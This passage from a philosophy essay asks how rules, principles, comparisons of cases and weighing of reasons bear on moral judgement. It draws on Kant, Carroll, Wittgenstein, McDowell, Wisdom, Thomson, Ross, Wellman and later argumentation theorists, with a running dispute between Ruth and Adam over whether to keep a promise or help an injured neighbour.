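Kant states the middle of this argument in two sentences and leaves the fifth step for the reader to supply. He calls the ability in the last step judgement, and describes it as a peculiar talent, a kind of "mother-wit", that people can practise but cannot be taught. A school can give a limited mind plenty of other people's rules, but the pupil must already have the power to use them. He adds in a footnote that the lack of this power is what we ordinarily call stupidity, that it has no remedy, and that one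 often meets it in learned people. Dunn (2020), in *What is orientation in judgment?*, traces the thought to an earlier note in which Kant wrote that there can be no rules for the application of rules. Kant first assigned the application of rules to what he called the healthy understanding, and only later made judgement a faculty in its own right.

Suppose the council defines a vehicle as any wheeled device that carries a person. The keeper can now turn away bicycles and admit toy cars too small to sit in, but he has to decide whether roller skates "carry" the skater. The definition also bans wheelchairs, so the council adds an exception for medical need. Then a visitor with a sprained ankle arrives on a scooter, and the keeper has to decide whether the exception applies. The definitions leave him with fewer doubtful cases than before, but Kant's argument implies that further definitions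 will never remove them all.

Kant's remark that nobody can teach judgement goes further than his argument. The six steps show at most that nobody can teach it by rules alone. Kant himself allows that the learned physician who misapplies his rules may have the natural power but too little training through examples and practice. He says the one great benefit of examples is that they sharpen judgement, and he compares them to a go-cart, the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk. He had reservations about them, because an example seldom fits a rule exactly and people who rely on examples come to use rules as formulas. Still, an instructor who takes a student through fifty cases and corrects her mistakes is teaching her something. Whether some people cannot learn from such teaching is an empirical question that a regress argument cannot answer.

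### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) suggests that even deduction is not free of this difficulty, though it may seem to leave nothing to the person who performs it. In the dialogue, Achilles takes a short argument from Euclid.

- A: If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.
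- Z: Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, and Achilles writes it down. The argument now has three premises, but the Tortoise does not yet accept that if all three are true, Z must be true, so that statement becomes D. Achilles protests that logic would now force him to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that anything logic tells him is worth writing down, and it goes into the notebook as E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have passed a thousand steps.

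According to Abeles and Moktefi's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), nobody published a reply to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, though philosophers now treat it as a classic. The usual diagnosis, which Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives, is that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. A rule of inference permits a person to move from some statements to another. Achilles' mistake was to turn the rule into one more statement for the Tortoise to accept, when the Tortoise was refusing to make the move. In the 1950s, the philosopher Peter Winch drew from this the general moral that learning to infer is learning to do something, and that no set of explicit instructions can completely capture any human activity.

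Carroll's regress resembles Kant's, but it does not show that deduction requires judgement. We use judgement to reach conclusions that the facts and the rules of logic leave open, but Z follows from A and B. A reader who accepts A and B and rejects Z has made a mistake, whereas Adam may not have made one about the wrist. People often complain that an appeal to judgement is suspect because the person making it cannot support her last step with a further rule. The dialogue provides a reply, because it shows that someone who draws a conclusion from Euclid cannot do so either.

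### The pupil who adds two

Both regresses concern a person who already understands the rule and needs to use it. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, asked what it means to understand a rule. In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to write down series of numbers on command and tests him on numbers up to 1000. She then asks him to continue the series "add 2" past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she tells him to look at what he has done, he doesn't see the problem and says that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally takes her order as we would take "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". He would be like someone who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

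The teacher can say that she meant him to write 1002, but she did not think of that step when she gave the order, and she could not have thought of every step. If she explains what she meant, he can take the explanation in his own way too. Wittgenstein concluded that interpretation cannot fix what a rule requires, because interpreting a rule only replaces one expression of it with another. If the right interpretation could make any action agree with the rule, another could make the same action conflict with it, and agreement and conflict would be empty notions. There must therefore be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and we find it in what people actually call obeying the rule or going against it. When someone has given all her reasons for going on as she does, she can only say, "This is simply what I do."

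So far this agrees with Kant, and extends his point to a rule nobody is ever in doubt about. But it is awkward support for a faculty of judgement. Wittgenstein writes that when he obeys a rule he does not choose, and that he obeys it "blindly". He also rejects the idea that a fresh intuition guides each step. If intuition is an inner voice, he asks, how does one know how to obey it, or that it is not misleading? He thought it would be almost more correct to say that each step needs a new decision. Most people follow a rule in the same way because they have had similar training and take part in the same customs.

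McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, nevertheless used the pupil to defend moral judgement. His opponent thinks a good person holds universal principles, perhaps without being able to put them into words, and deduces from them and the facts what to do on each occasion. Morality would then be *codifiable*, meaning that somebody could state it in full as rules that anyone could apply to new cases. McDowell thinks that no reasonably adult moral outlook is codifiable. However subtle a code we wrote, applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. This need not mean that we had changed our minds, since the code might never have captured what we thought.

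This uncodifiability thesis rests mainly on experience and on Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. McDowell offers no proof of it, but he uses the example of the pupil to argue at length that loyalty to reason does not require us to reject it. We tend to imagine that someone who understands "add 2" has a mental mechanism that will keep producing the right numbers. But our only evidence for the mechanism is a finite run of answers, which is compatible with the pupil writing 1004 next. McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that he will write 1002, though believing in the mechanism adds nothing to our grounds. Our confidence rests on what the American philosopher Stanley Cavell called "the whirl of organism", the interests, feelings and sense of similarity that people happen to share. A person continuing a series of numbers depends on that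 shared sense as much as a person calling a remark unkind, but in arithmetic we overlook this because nobody disagrees.

McDowell also points out that a child learns what kindness is from a few examples and some talk about them, and then recognises it in situations unlike any of these. If this required a universal formula, she would have had to guess it from those few examples, although the adults who taught her could not state it. McDowell finds it less mysterious to suppose that the teaching made her sensitive to new kinds of similarity. Linguists who credit children with unstated rules of grammar would disagree, so this argument is weaker than the one about the pupil.

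### Hard cases

For McDowell, a hard case is one in which people disagree about whether a concept applies and no argument settles the matter. Adam has given all his reasons for calling the wrist an emergency, Ruth is not persuaded, and he says, "But don't you see?" A critic can pose a dilemma. Perhaps Adam could, with enough ingenuity, state the exact conditions for an emergency. His argument would then be a deduction, and if Ruth rejected the conditions, she would only be using the word for a different concept, so they would never have really disagreed. Or perhaps there are no such conditions. In that case, the critic says, Adam has merely decided how to use the word and is under the illusion that he is applying the concept correctly.

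McDowell replies that the critic assumes we can apply a concept correctly only by following a formula that compels the answer. The example of the pupil is meant to show that even a formula compels only people who share our sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If we can be right about 1002 while depending on that sense, then Adam's dependence on it does not by itself show that he cannot be right about the wrist.

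This resolves the dilemma, but the two cases still differ, as McDowell concedes when he remarks that there are no hard cases in mathematics. Almost everyone writes 1002. Ruth and Adam agree that a heart attack is an emergency and a hangnail is not, but their shared sense of what counts as an emergency does not settle the case they dispute. A critic can accept everything McDowell says about arithmetic and still maintain that nothing makes one answer correct in such a case. McDowell has shown that there could be a right answer without a formula, but not that there is one here, and he says himself that the question of what one should do does not always have a single right answer.

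McDowell is more persuasive about the words "Don't you see?" Wittgenstein's teacher gets nowhere with them because she can only repeat examples that the pupil has already misunderstood. But Adam can describe the same facts in a way that makes Ruth attend to what three hours with a broken bone are like. He can also ask what the exception for emergencies is for. If we excuse people who break promises in an emergency because nobody should have to suffer for the sake of an arrangement, the wrist qualifies. Ruth can answer that we excuse them because some needs cannot wait, and that this one can. Neither argument is a proof, but each gives the other person something relevant to examine and perhaps reject, and McDowell sees no reason to deny that this is an appeal to reason. Fuller argued about the truck in the same way. McDowell also allows that a good judge may not see the answer at first glance.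 Seeing a case properly can take her as much effort as bringing someone else to see it.

Hart thought that laws are incurably incomplete and that judges have to choose in the penumbra. He found this less mysterious than saying, as some lawyers do, that a judge who consults the aims of a rule discovers what was latent in it all along. He did not think the choice arbitrary, because a decision made in the light of some aim can be sound without being logically conclusive. But the aim need not be a moral one. Hart imagines a court under the Nazi regime that asks which sentence would best terrorise the public and keep the prisoner's family in suspense. The judges would be choosing intelligently, and could choose well or badly by their own standard. Someone can therefore apply rules skilfully without knowing anything about what is right.

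### Whether a disposition could stop the regress

A thermostat set to 19 degrees turns on the heating when the room is colder than that. It needs no second rule about what counts as colder than 19 degrees, so no regress arises. A calculator can add 2 to 1000 and get 1002 without any of the statements in Achilles' notebook. Neither device has judgement. So perhaps Kant's argument proves only that anyone who applies a rule must at some point have a disposition, a settled tendency to respond to certain things in certain ways. Such tendencies could come from people's nature and upbringing, and having them would not show that people have an ability to get things right.

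Wittgenstein remarks that we talk as if a machine's future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts can bend, break off or melt. A faulty calculator that adds 2 to 1000 and gets 1004 is doing what its circuits dispose it to do. We call the result an error because we compare it with the way people add, not with the calculator's own tendencies. Likewise, a person's training to react to a signpost in a certain way explains why he turned left, but not what makes turning left correct. Wittgenstein thinks that correctness requires a regular custom of using signposts.

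In McDowell's variation on the pupil example, the pupil reaches 1000 and writes 1002, 1004, as we expect, but with a feeling of dissociation. What he is writing no longer seems to him to continue the series, and it is as if sheer habit had taken over from his reason. His answers are right, and a disposition would account for them, but seeing that 1002 comes next is not why he writes it. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism may underlie what people do, and that scientists could use it to predict their answers, but he denies that it gives a person grounds for an answer.

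These replies establish that a correct application is more than the output of a disposition, but they do not yet establish a special ability, because a custom and the trained dispositions of its participants might account for all the correctness there is. But a disposition can also depart from a rule. Suppose the council fits the park gate with a sensor that lowers a barrier in front of anything heavier than 200 kilograms. It lets a moped through and stops an ambulance on its way to a jogger who has collapsed. No case is hard for the sensor, because it responds to weight, whereas the council's rule was about vehicles. A keeper who sees that the barrier should not have stopped the ambulance is judging the sensor by the rule and its purpose, and he can give his reasons. If some keepers are better at this than others, they have a skill.

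The council could install a cleverer sensor, but whether a mechanism could match a good keeper in every case is part of the question of whether judgement reduces to rules. The example shows what Kant's argument lacks. The regress proves that applying a rule ends in something other than a further rule. To show that this something is an ability, one must add that people do it well or badly and can recognise and correct their mistakes. The ambulance case is evidence of that because nearly everyone agrees about it. Ruth and Adam's dispute is much weaker evidence because neither can point to a mistake that the other would recognise.

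### Principles that need judgement

Defenders of moral principles have a different complaint, that they never denied any of this. In *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, R. Jay Wallace (1991) says that McDowell attacks a caricature when he describes people who apply principles mechanically. Followers of Kant such as Onora O'Neill and John Rawls hold that a person should test the principle behind her action by asking whether everyone could act on it, but they also stress how much perception and intelligence she needs to identify that principle and put it into practice. The test may tell her that she ought to be kind, but she won't get far without the judgement and imagination to work out what would be kind in her situation and culture. On this view, Kant was right that rules require judgement, and this is no objection to a morality of rules.

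Wallace also thinks that McDowell fails to distinguish a code that sets out a complete conception of a good life from one that only constrains how we may pursue our lives. It is doubtful that anyone could write down the complete conception. But Kantians are interested in the constraints, and McDowell gives no general reason to think that nobody could state those. Wallace's favourite example is T. M. Scanlon's principle that we should act in ways we can justify to others on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

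McDowell notes that any universal formula we arrive at will contain terms that raise hard cases of their own. If the principle is to be kind and we need judgement to know what is kind, then judgement decides much of the matter, and it is unclear how much the principle contributes. The same is true of Scanlon's principle, whose "reasonably" is at least as open as "vehicle". Your friend might object to missing the interview and your neighbour to three hours of pain, and we can apply the principle only once we have decided which objection is more reasonable. A defender of principles can still say that they rule out some answers and fix what the argument is about, even if they do not settle it.

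Wallace then asks what McDowell would put in place of principles. We would have little cause to trust a judge who simply saw the right answer and could give no reason for it. Wallace imagines a driver who stops on her way home to help a stranger push his car out of a snowbank, but who would not stop if she were taking a badly injured friend to hospital. She should at least be able to point to a morally relevant difference between the two cases. Wallace therefore prefers to read McDowell as treating the good judge as a connoisseur, like a wine expert who can explain what makes a particular wine good or bad without having a formula for good wine.

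The comparison with wine raises two difficulties, which Wallace regards as serious but not decisive. We credit connoisseurs with discernment only if they largely agree, and people who seem equally thoughtful disagree a great deal about morality. If McDowell limited the comparison to smaller communities whose members do agree, each community's reasons would be open only to people who had grown up in it, and would have no more claim on outsiders than a taste for twelve-tone music or televised darts. But we expect morality to make demands on people who do not already see the point of it. Wallace thinks principles are better suited to this, because people who disagree can use them as a common framework.

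McDowell can reply that we should expect disagreement if moral matters are very hard to see clearly. He thinks selfish fantasy distorts our view of them, so each of us should be less sure of our own verdicts. The reply is consistent, but people who disagreed about something on which there was no truth could make it too, so it is not evidence that Ruth or Adam is seeing anything. He has less to say about outsiders. Someone who lacks the judgement to recognise kindness cannot apply the principle "be kind" either, so principles do not remove the need for a decent upbringing. But a stranger who cannot see why a verdict is right can still ask which principle it rests on, and can object if the person who gave it ignores that principle the next day. Principles are therefore useful in public argument, whether or not people who judge well use them to reach their verdicts.

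## Comparing cases and weighing reasons

The driver in Wallace's example, who stops to help a stranger but would not stop with an injured friend in the car, can defend this without stating a principle. She can point to the difference between the two cases, or she can set out the reasons for and against stopping in each. In *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, the philosopher Trudy Govier (1987) argues that logicians have mostly neglected both ways of arguing. She found the comparison of cases in the work of John Wisdom and the weighing of reasons in that of Carl Wellman. Such arguments are not deductions, and they make no predictions that observation could confirm. If some of them are still good arguments, Ruth and Adam can do more than repeat their verdicts.

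### Wisdom and the blank cheques

In "Gods" (1944), Wisdom imagined two people who return to their long-neglected garden and find some of the old plants flourishing among the weeds. One thinks that a gardener has been coming, and the other doubts it. They examine the garden, question the neighbours and learn what happens to untended gardens. They come to agree about everything they could observe but still disagree about the gardener. Wisdom was thinking of belief in God. He argued that people can go on reasoning once the facts are agreed, since lawyers often do.

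In one of his legal examples, a Mr A gave signed blank cheques to a clerk he had trusted for years, and the court has to decide whether Mr A took reasonable care. To fill in the story, suppose the clerk wrote himself a cheque for £20,000 and vanished, and the bank refuses to refund the money because it thinks Mr A was negligent. Both sides accept that the clerk had served honestly for fifteen years, that Mr A was going abroad for a month, and that he could have asked the bank to require a second signature. No further witness would help. A definition wouldn't help either, because negligence just means failing to take reasonable care. Counsel can still argue, in roughly these steps.

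1. Find a case that both sides call negligent, such as leaving a signed blank cheque on a café table.
2. Find a case that both sides call careful enough, such as letting a clerk keep the key to the petty cash.
3. Set out how Mr A's conduct resembles each and differs from it. Like the café customer, he put an unlimited sum within someone else's reach. Unlike the customer, he chose the person, and he had fifteen years of evidence that the man was honest.
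4. Test which differences matter by changing them. If the clerk had started work that Monday, most people would call Mr A negligent, so the length of service matters. Changing the colour of the clerk's hair makes no difference.
5. Decide which of the agreed cases Mr A's conduct resembles more closely in the respects that matter.

Wisdom wrote that the reasons in such an argument are like "the legs of a chair, not the links of a chain". A proof is worthless if one link breaks, but if it emerges that the clerk had served for twelve years and not fifteen, Mr A's defence is slightly weaker and still stands. Wisdom thought the judge's ruling was a decision, though not an arbitrary one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Wisdom (1904-1993)* reports that he later extended this idea to philosophical doubts in general, which he took to be requests for a decision, not for information.

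People also reason from case to case in science, but they do it there to make predictions. A researcher who feeds the sweetener cyclamate to rats wants to know what it will do to people, and later experience can show whether she was right. She needs real rats, whereas counsel can compare Mr A with an imaginary customer. The court's question is not merely about words either. Wisdom proposed that if a dispute is merely verbal, the parties' past use of the word will explain it. But the two barristers may have applied "negligent" to exactly the same people until now and disagree only about Mr A.

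In lectures at the University of Virginia in 1957, which circulated for decades in typescript, Wisdom claimed that case-by-case reasoning is more basic than deduction or induction, because both presuppose that people have applied words correctly to particular things. Suppose a rule says that negligent customers bear their own losses. Before a judge can deduce that Mr A must bear the loss, she must class him as negligent, and Wisdom held that she can justify doing so only by comparing his case with agreed cases of negligence. This offers a way out of Kant's regress, since a person who can't tell whether a rule covers a case may look at examples instead of another rule. That person still needs judgement to see which resemblances count.

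### Thomson's violinist

The cases compared need not be real, and moral philosophers often invent them. One of the best known is in "A Defense of Abortion" (1971) by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up in a hospital bed, back to back with a famous violinist who is unconscious. He has a fatal kidney disease, you alone have the right blood type, and the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and connected his circulation to yours. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months, but he will die if you unplug yourself before then. Thomson expects you to think that staying would be very kind but not obligatory.

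Thomson uses the violinist example to answer a common argument against abortion, which holds that a fetus is a person, that every person has a right to life, and that this right outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in her own body. She grants, for the sake of argument, that the fetus is a person. The violinist is certainly a person with a right to life, yet you may disconnect him. So a right to life does not by itself include a right to use someone else's body. If a woman who is pregnant against her will is in a relevantly similar position, she too may refuse to let her body be used.

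Critics reply that the cases differ. Some say the kidnapping makes the story resemble pregnancy after rape but not pregnancy after voluntary sex. Thomson answers with further cases. If you open a window to air a stuffy room and a burglar climbs in, he does not acquire a right to stay, even though you knew that burglars come through windows. Or suppose that seeds drift about like pollen and grow into people if they take root in a carpet. If one gets in through a defect in the fine mesh over your windows, she thinks it has no right to use your house. Other critics say that a parent owes more to her own child than to a stranger, or that unplugging the violinist lets him die whereas abortion kills. Each critic has to claim that the difference exists and that it matters. Anyone can test whether it matters by considering another case, for instance by asking whether you would have to stay in bed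 if the violinist were your grown-up son.

If pregnancy and being connected to the violinist are relevantly similar, they should be judged alike, but the similarity does not determine what that judgement should be. Someone who found the cases alike but felt sure that abortion is wrong could conclude that you must stay connected to the violinist. Thomson's argument persuades only readers who are more confident about the violinist than about pregnancy.

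### The premise behind the comparison

Many logicians suspect that such arguments are deductions with a premise left out. Suppose the bank's counsel argues that Mr A was negligent because the café customer was negligent and both put an unlimited sum within another person's reach. The conclusion does not follow from these premises, but it would if counsel added that everyone who puts an unlimited sum within another person's reach is negligent.

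Govier replies that adding the universal premise destroys the argument it was meant to complete, because we can then apply the premise directly to Mr A and no longer need the café customer. The logicians Susan Stebbing and Monroe Beardsley accepted this result and treated comparison as a psychological aid that reminds us of a general truth. Govier asks why, if we know the general truth, we should need such a roundabout reminder. In most cases we don't know it. The premise about unlimited sums is probably false, since it would make anyone who shares a bank account with a spouse guilty, and nobody has a corrected version ready. The critic has therefore made the inference valid by adding a premise that is less certain than the conclusion.

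She cites Descartes as a precedent. His critics said that "I think, therefore I am" was a syllogism lacking the premise "Everything that thinks exists". He answered that a person learns this general truth from his own case, by seeing that he could not think unless he existed.

Renford Bambrough, who defended Wisdom's view in *Moral Scepticism and Moral Knowledge* (1979), had a stronger argument, which was that a universal rule cannot be the fundamental ground for a verdict on one of its instances. The rule that everyone who hands over blank cheques is negligent covers Mr A too. Anyone who doubts that Mr A was negligent must therefore doubt the rule, since he may be the exception. To persuade the doubter we need to cite other people, but the rule cannot refer to them without also referring to Mr A. The rule "does not compete, but simply awards itself the prize", as Bambrough put it. We may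 state the rule once we are convinced it has no exceptions, but by then we have already judged the cases.

Bambrough's argument works against rules that get all their support from their instances, but some rules have other support. We can accept that no even number above two is prime without examining 1,000,006, because the proof does not check the numbers one by one. A council's ban on vehicles binds visitors to the park because the council enacted it. A moral principle with comparable backing, for example from a theory of what people could reasonably agree to, could be a real ground for a verdict. Bambrough therefore needs to add that moral principles lack such backing, which many followers of Kant would deny.

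W. H. Shaw and L. R. Ashley agreed that people compare cases without an intervening generalisation, but thought that we ultimately need a theory of which similarities are relevant. Wisdom called this demand "Euclid's disease" and thought judgements about relevance needed no deeper justification. Govier is less dismissive of the demand, admitting that it is uncomfortable to insist that one thing just is relevant and another just isn't, and that a well-established theory would help. But she points out that such a theory gets its credibility partly from verdicts on cases, and that applying it requires comparing new cases with old ones.

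In a later preface she mentions a more modest way to make the argument deductive, which is to add the premise that if the café customer was negligent, so was Mr A. The argument is then valid and keeps the customer in it. But counsel could hardly know that this premise is true without having compared the two cases and found no difference that matters. The judgement has to come before the deduction, as it did with the bridge premise that Ruth could tailor to her own situation.

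### Ross on conflicting duties

Comparing cases requires people to see which features matter, and often several matter at once and support different conclusions. Ross built his moral theory around this fact. He listed duties of fidelity (such as keeping promises), reparation for wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others, and he did not claim the list was complete. He apologised for calling them "prima facie" duties, since the phrase suggests something that only looks like a duty at first sight.

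Ross compared the features of an act to forces acting on a body. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in a certain direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, one feature is enough to give an act a tendency to be right or wrong, but whether the act is right depends on its whole nature. The comparison fails in one important way, because physicists have a rule for adding forces, while Ross thought there were no general rules for estimating how stringent conflicting duties are. He said only that some kinds of duty, such as not harming people, normally count for more than others, such as helping them.

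Ross thought that we learn general moral principles from particular cases. We first see that a particular act is prima facie right because it keeps a promise, and from such cases we come to see that this holds for all promises. Descartes and Bambrough describe the same order of discovery, although Ross thought that the principle, once grasped, is certain and as self-evident as a mathematical axiom. When duties conflict, he thought we can have only opinions about what to do, and he quoted Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. By perception Ross meant the sense of our duty that we have after full reflection. He called this sense "highly fallible, but it is the only guide we have to our duty".

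For Ross, reflection comes before the perception of a duty. That reflection consists of reasons, and it should be possible to describe how they support the verdict. This is a reply to the complaint that, by appealing to "perception", Ross stops giving reasons where we most need them. If Ruth perceives one duty and Adam another, the complaint goes, neither seems to have anything to say to the other.

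### Wellman's conductive arguments

Wellman tried to do this in *Challenge and Response* (1971). He called the reasoning "conduction" and defined it by four conditions. The conclusion is about an individual case, the reasoner draws it nonconclusively, the premises are about the same case, and they make no appeal to other cases. The last condition separates conduction from Wisdom's case-by-case reasoning. The premises of a comparison also need one another, because we can infer nothing about Mr A from the café customer's negligence until we add that the two are alike. In a conductive argument each premise counts by itself, so Wisdom's image of the legs of a chair fits conduction better than it fits a bare comparison.

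Wellman distinguished three patterns, which the following examples paraphrase.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| One reason for the conclusion | He has been kind to you, so you ought to help him. |
| Several reasons for it | You promised your son a trip to the cinema, the film is good and you are free this afternoon, so you ought to take him. |
| Reasons for and against | Your lawn needs cutting, but the film is ideal for children and will have gone by tomorrow, so you ought to take your son. |

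One can look for a hidden premise here too. Wellman, in Govier's summary, considers three candidates for an argument from a promise. "You should always keep your promises" is false. "You should keep your promises, other things being equal" is true, but one must already have judged the case to know whether other things are equal. "You should keep your promises in circumstances of exactly this kind" cannot be written out in advance, because nobody can list all the circumstances that might matter. Searle's derivation of "ought" from "is" ran into the difficulty with the second premise.

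Wellman wanted the father in the lawn example to weigh the reasons as if he were picking up two objects and judging which is heavier, not as if he were using a pair of scales, from which anyone could read the same result. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) defends this image against the objection that it makes weighing a private matter. People of ordinary strength largely agree about which objects are heavy, and they make allowances for the very strong and the very weak. Assigning numbers to the reasons would not obviously be better, because the choice of numbers can decide the result. For example, four strong reasons for a conclusion lose by 12 to 15 against five moderate and five weak ones if strong, moderate and weak reasons count 3, 2 and 1, but win by 40 to 35 if they count 10, 5 and 2.

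The image of weighing has a weakness. Two people who disagree about which of two stones is heavier can put them on a balance, and over time they can learn who judges weight more reliably by hand, but there is no balance for comparing promises with pain. Wellman conceded as much. Possin (2016), in *Conductive Arguments*, cites Wellman's advice to think such an argument through again when unsure of it, and his admission that this check is notoriously unreliable. Wellman's only other suggestion was to expose the argument to criticism from as many people as possible and see whether it survives.

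### Adler's argument that weighing is impossible

The philosopher Jonathan Adler argued that arguments of Wellman's third pattern cannot exist. His reason, as Blair (2013) summarises it in *Are conductive arguments really not possible?*, is that anyone who offers such an argument is committed to two incompatible claims.

- The father reaches his conclusion without nullifying the consideration against it. The lawn still needs cutting, and this still counts.
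- He accepts the conclusion as true. He believes outright that he ought to take his son, and the belief no longer comes with the premises attached.

Adler thinks that a consideration that still counts against a conclusion should leave some doubt about it. If the father believes outright that he ought to go to the cinema, he must think the state of the lawn is no longer an objection. If it is still an objection, he is entitled only to a weaker belief, such as that the film gives him a reason to go. Adler concludes that an "ought" holds only if the opposing considerations no longer count against it, and then there is nothing left to weigh.

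Some defenders of conduction accept part of this. On Yun Xie's view, a speaker who says "although your lawn needs cutting" does not make his argument any weaker or stronger, but he looks honest and open-minded, and so is more persuasive. Bermejo-Luque (2019), in *The Appraisal of Conductions*, objects that people also reason like this when there is nobody to persuade, as when someone privately decides that although she would be entitled to answer an insult, she had better keep quiet. She agrees that the clause about the lawn is a concession and not a premise. But she thinks it bears on whether the film's merits are enough to support the conclusion, and that an evaluator would have to consider the lawn even if the speaker had not mentioned it.

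Blair himself replies in later work that Adler misread "nonconclusive". The word describes the support that the premises give, and a person can believe something outright from premises that do not guarantee it. Opposing considerations reduce that support but may still leave enough for outright belief. This seems right as far as it goes, since most of what we believe outright about the past or about other people rests on such evidence.

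Ross gives a different reply. He observed that when we rightly break a promise to relieve someone's distress, we still recognise the duty to keep it. We feel compunction, though not shame, and we think we ought to make it up somehow to the person we have let down. If the neighbour's pain had cancelled the promise, you would owe your friend no amends. By contrast, if your friend rings to say that the interview is off, the promise no longer counts for anything and you have nothing to make up for.

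So "nullified" can mean that a consideration has been outweighed or that it no longer exists. The father who goes to the cinema must think that the need to mow the lawn is outweighed, and a defender of weighing can agree. He can still think that the lawn needs mowing, and he may well mow it the next day. The state of the lawn is a reason against going to the cinema. Once he has taken full account of it, it need not also be a reason to doubt his verdict, and Adler's two claims conflict only if it is.

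### Possin and Hitchcock on whether this is a special kind of argument

Possin makes the more deflationary criticism that conductive arguments are simply inductive. In a deductive argument the premises should guarantee the conclusion, and in an inductive argument they should make it at least probable. Conductive arguments offer no guarantee, so he counts them as inductive and denies that there is a third kind. One of Govier's examples concludes that a woman would be a good manager because she has experience, handles people well and knows the business. Possin points out that this assumes, as any prediction does, that her past qualities will carry over into the future. He also imagines drawing a marble from a jar a thousand times and getting a red one nine hundred times. We predict that the next will be red, although the other hundred draws count against it. This is a textbook induction, but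 it would be a conductive argument by the definition of the third pattern.

*Appeals to Considerations* (Hitchcock 2013) gives a way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. In the arguments that interested Wellman, the conclusion gives the subject a status that depends on the features the premises cite. For example, whether a hotel is worth going back to could not change while its beach, rooms and food stayed the same. The colour of the next marble is a further fact, which we can find out by looking, without knowing anything about the earlier draws. Ruth has no such way to check whether you ought to keep your promise. Possin can call both arguments inductive, but the word would then cover some questions that observation can settle and others that it cannot.

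Possin's criticism of a proposal by Hans Hansen is more damaging. Hansen suggested that an argument with reasons on both sides contains the unstated premise that the reasons in favour outweigh the reasons against. Possin replied with Carroll's regress. A person who accepted all the reasons and Hansen's premise could still ask why she should draw the conclusion, and would need another premise, and so on. Hansen answered that his premise concerns one particular argument and is not a general rule of inference. But Possin noted that the premise Achilles added in Carroll's dialogue was also about one particular triangle.

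If Possin is right, "the promise outweighs the pain" gives Ruth no extra reason for her verdict and only describes what she is doing when she reaches it. A broken promise and three hours of pain are different kinds of loss, but a claim that one thing outweighs another can be a premise when the two are of the same kind. In one of Derek Parfit's examples, a rescuer can save either one person's life or another's leg, and the fact that death would be the greater loss is a reason to save the life.

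Possin still calls weighing primary to practical reasoning, and admits that he too has no formula for choosing between positions. He objects that the word "conduction" does not help anyone weigh reasons, since Govier's own textbook tells readers that they must supply the good judgement themselves. This is a fair objection to a theory of argument, but it does not affect the case for judgement.

Hitchcock thinks that this form of reasoning is real and common. He classified 49 per cent of a sample of arguments by callers to radio talk shows as this type or closely related ones, and 28 per cent of a sample from books in a university library. But he objects to the picture of weighing and to Govier's procedure for it. She asks the evaluator to judge how strong each reason is, how strong the reasons on each side are together, how large the difference is, and whether it is large enough. For an argument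 with three reasons in favour and two against, Hitchcock counts nine separate judgements of quantity, any of which could be wrong.

Govier offers some help with judging the strength of a reason, which she considers strong if the corresponding generalisation has few exceptions. "Other things being equal, whatever cuts social costs should be legal" has many exceptions. For example, we would not abolish schools for blind children to save money. Saving money is therefore a weak reason for legalising euthanasia. Robert Pinto objected that this method is circular, and Hitchcock finds the objection convincing. To know that the schools are an exception, we must already have judged that the children's interests matter more than the money.

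Hitchcock prefers to treat weighing as a last resort. People who deliberate well often change the proposal so that an objection no longer applies. For example, opponents of voluntary euthanasia warn that relatives or doctors might abuse it. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, which allows doctors to prescribe life-ending drugs to terminally ill patients, addresses such worries with conditions such as a second physician's confirmation, repeated requests and waiting periods. Similarly, it makes sense to ring the employer and ask for a later interview before deciding whom to let down. Ruth and Adam's dispute begins only after remedies like this have failed, so they have to compare or weigh.

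### What is left for Ruth and Adam to judge

Suppose Adam and Ruth both once approved when a colleague, Leila, broke a promise to drive her brother to an interview and took a stranger with a scalded arm to hospital instead. Adam can say the wrist is no different. Ruth replies that the scald might have left a permanent scar without prompt treatment, whereas the wrist will heal equally well after three hours. Adam then asks her to imagine that the scald carried no such risk. If Ruth says Leila would still have been right, the risk does not explain why she judged the cases differently, and she must find another difference or change her mind about one of the cases. If she says Leila would have been wrong, she is consistent, and Adam has learned that they disagree about how much weight pain has on its own.

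The demand for consistency can expose a judge who gives reasons that she doesn't follow, but it can't show which of two judges is right if both follow theirs. Judges have to decide for themselves which earlier case to use, which differences matter and what to say about each variation. If Ruth finds no relevant difference, she must also decide whether to give up her verdict about you or her verdict about Leila.

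Ruth and Adam start from the same list of reasons. Ruth says that although the neighbour will be in pain for three hours, you ought to drive your friend, because you promised and the job matters. Adam says that although you promised and the job matters, you ought to drive the neighbour, because of the pain. The arguments have the same form and mention the same facts, and differ only in which facts come after "although". Each can still correct the other's mistakes. If Ruth lists the promise, the friend's trust and the friend's disappointment as three reasons, Adam can ask whether she is counting one thing three times. If Adam leaves out the job, Ruth can remind him of it. After correcting such mistakes, they still have to judge how much each reason counts in these circumstances.

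Adam and Ruth can use comparisons to locate their disagreement more precisely. Both would break the promise if the neighbour faced twelve hours of such pain, and neither would for ten minutes. By considering cases in between, they might discover that Adam would break it once the pain lasted two hours, and Ruth only once it lasted five. This may make each of them wonder what the other has noticed. But they will still disagree about any case between two hours and five, and weighing the reasons again will lead each of them back to the verdict they already hold.

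## Choosing which belief to give up when several conflict

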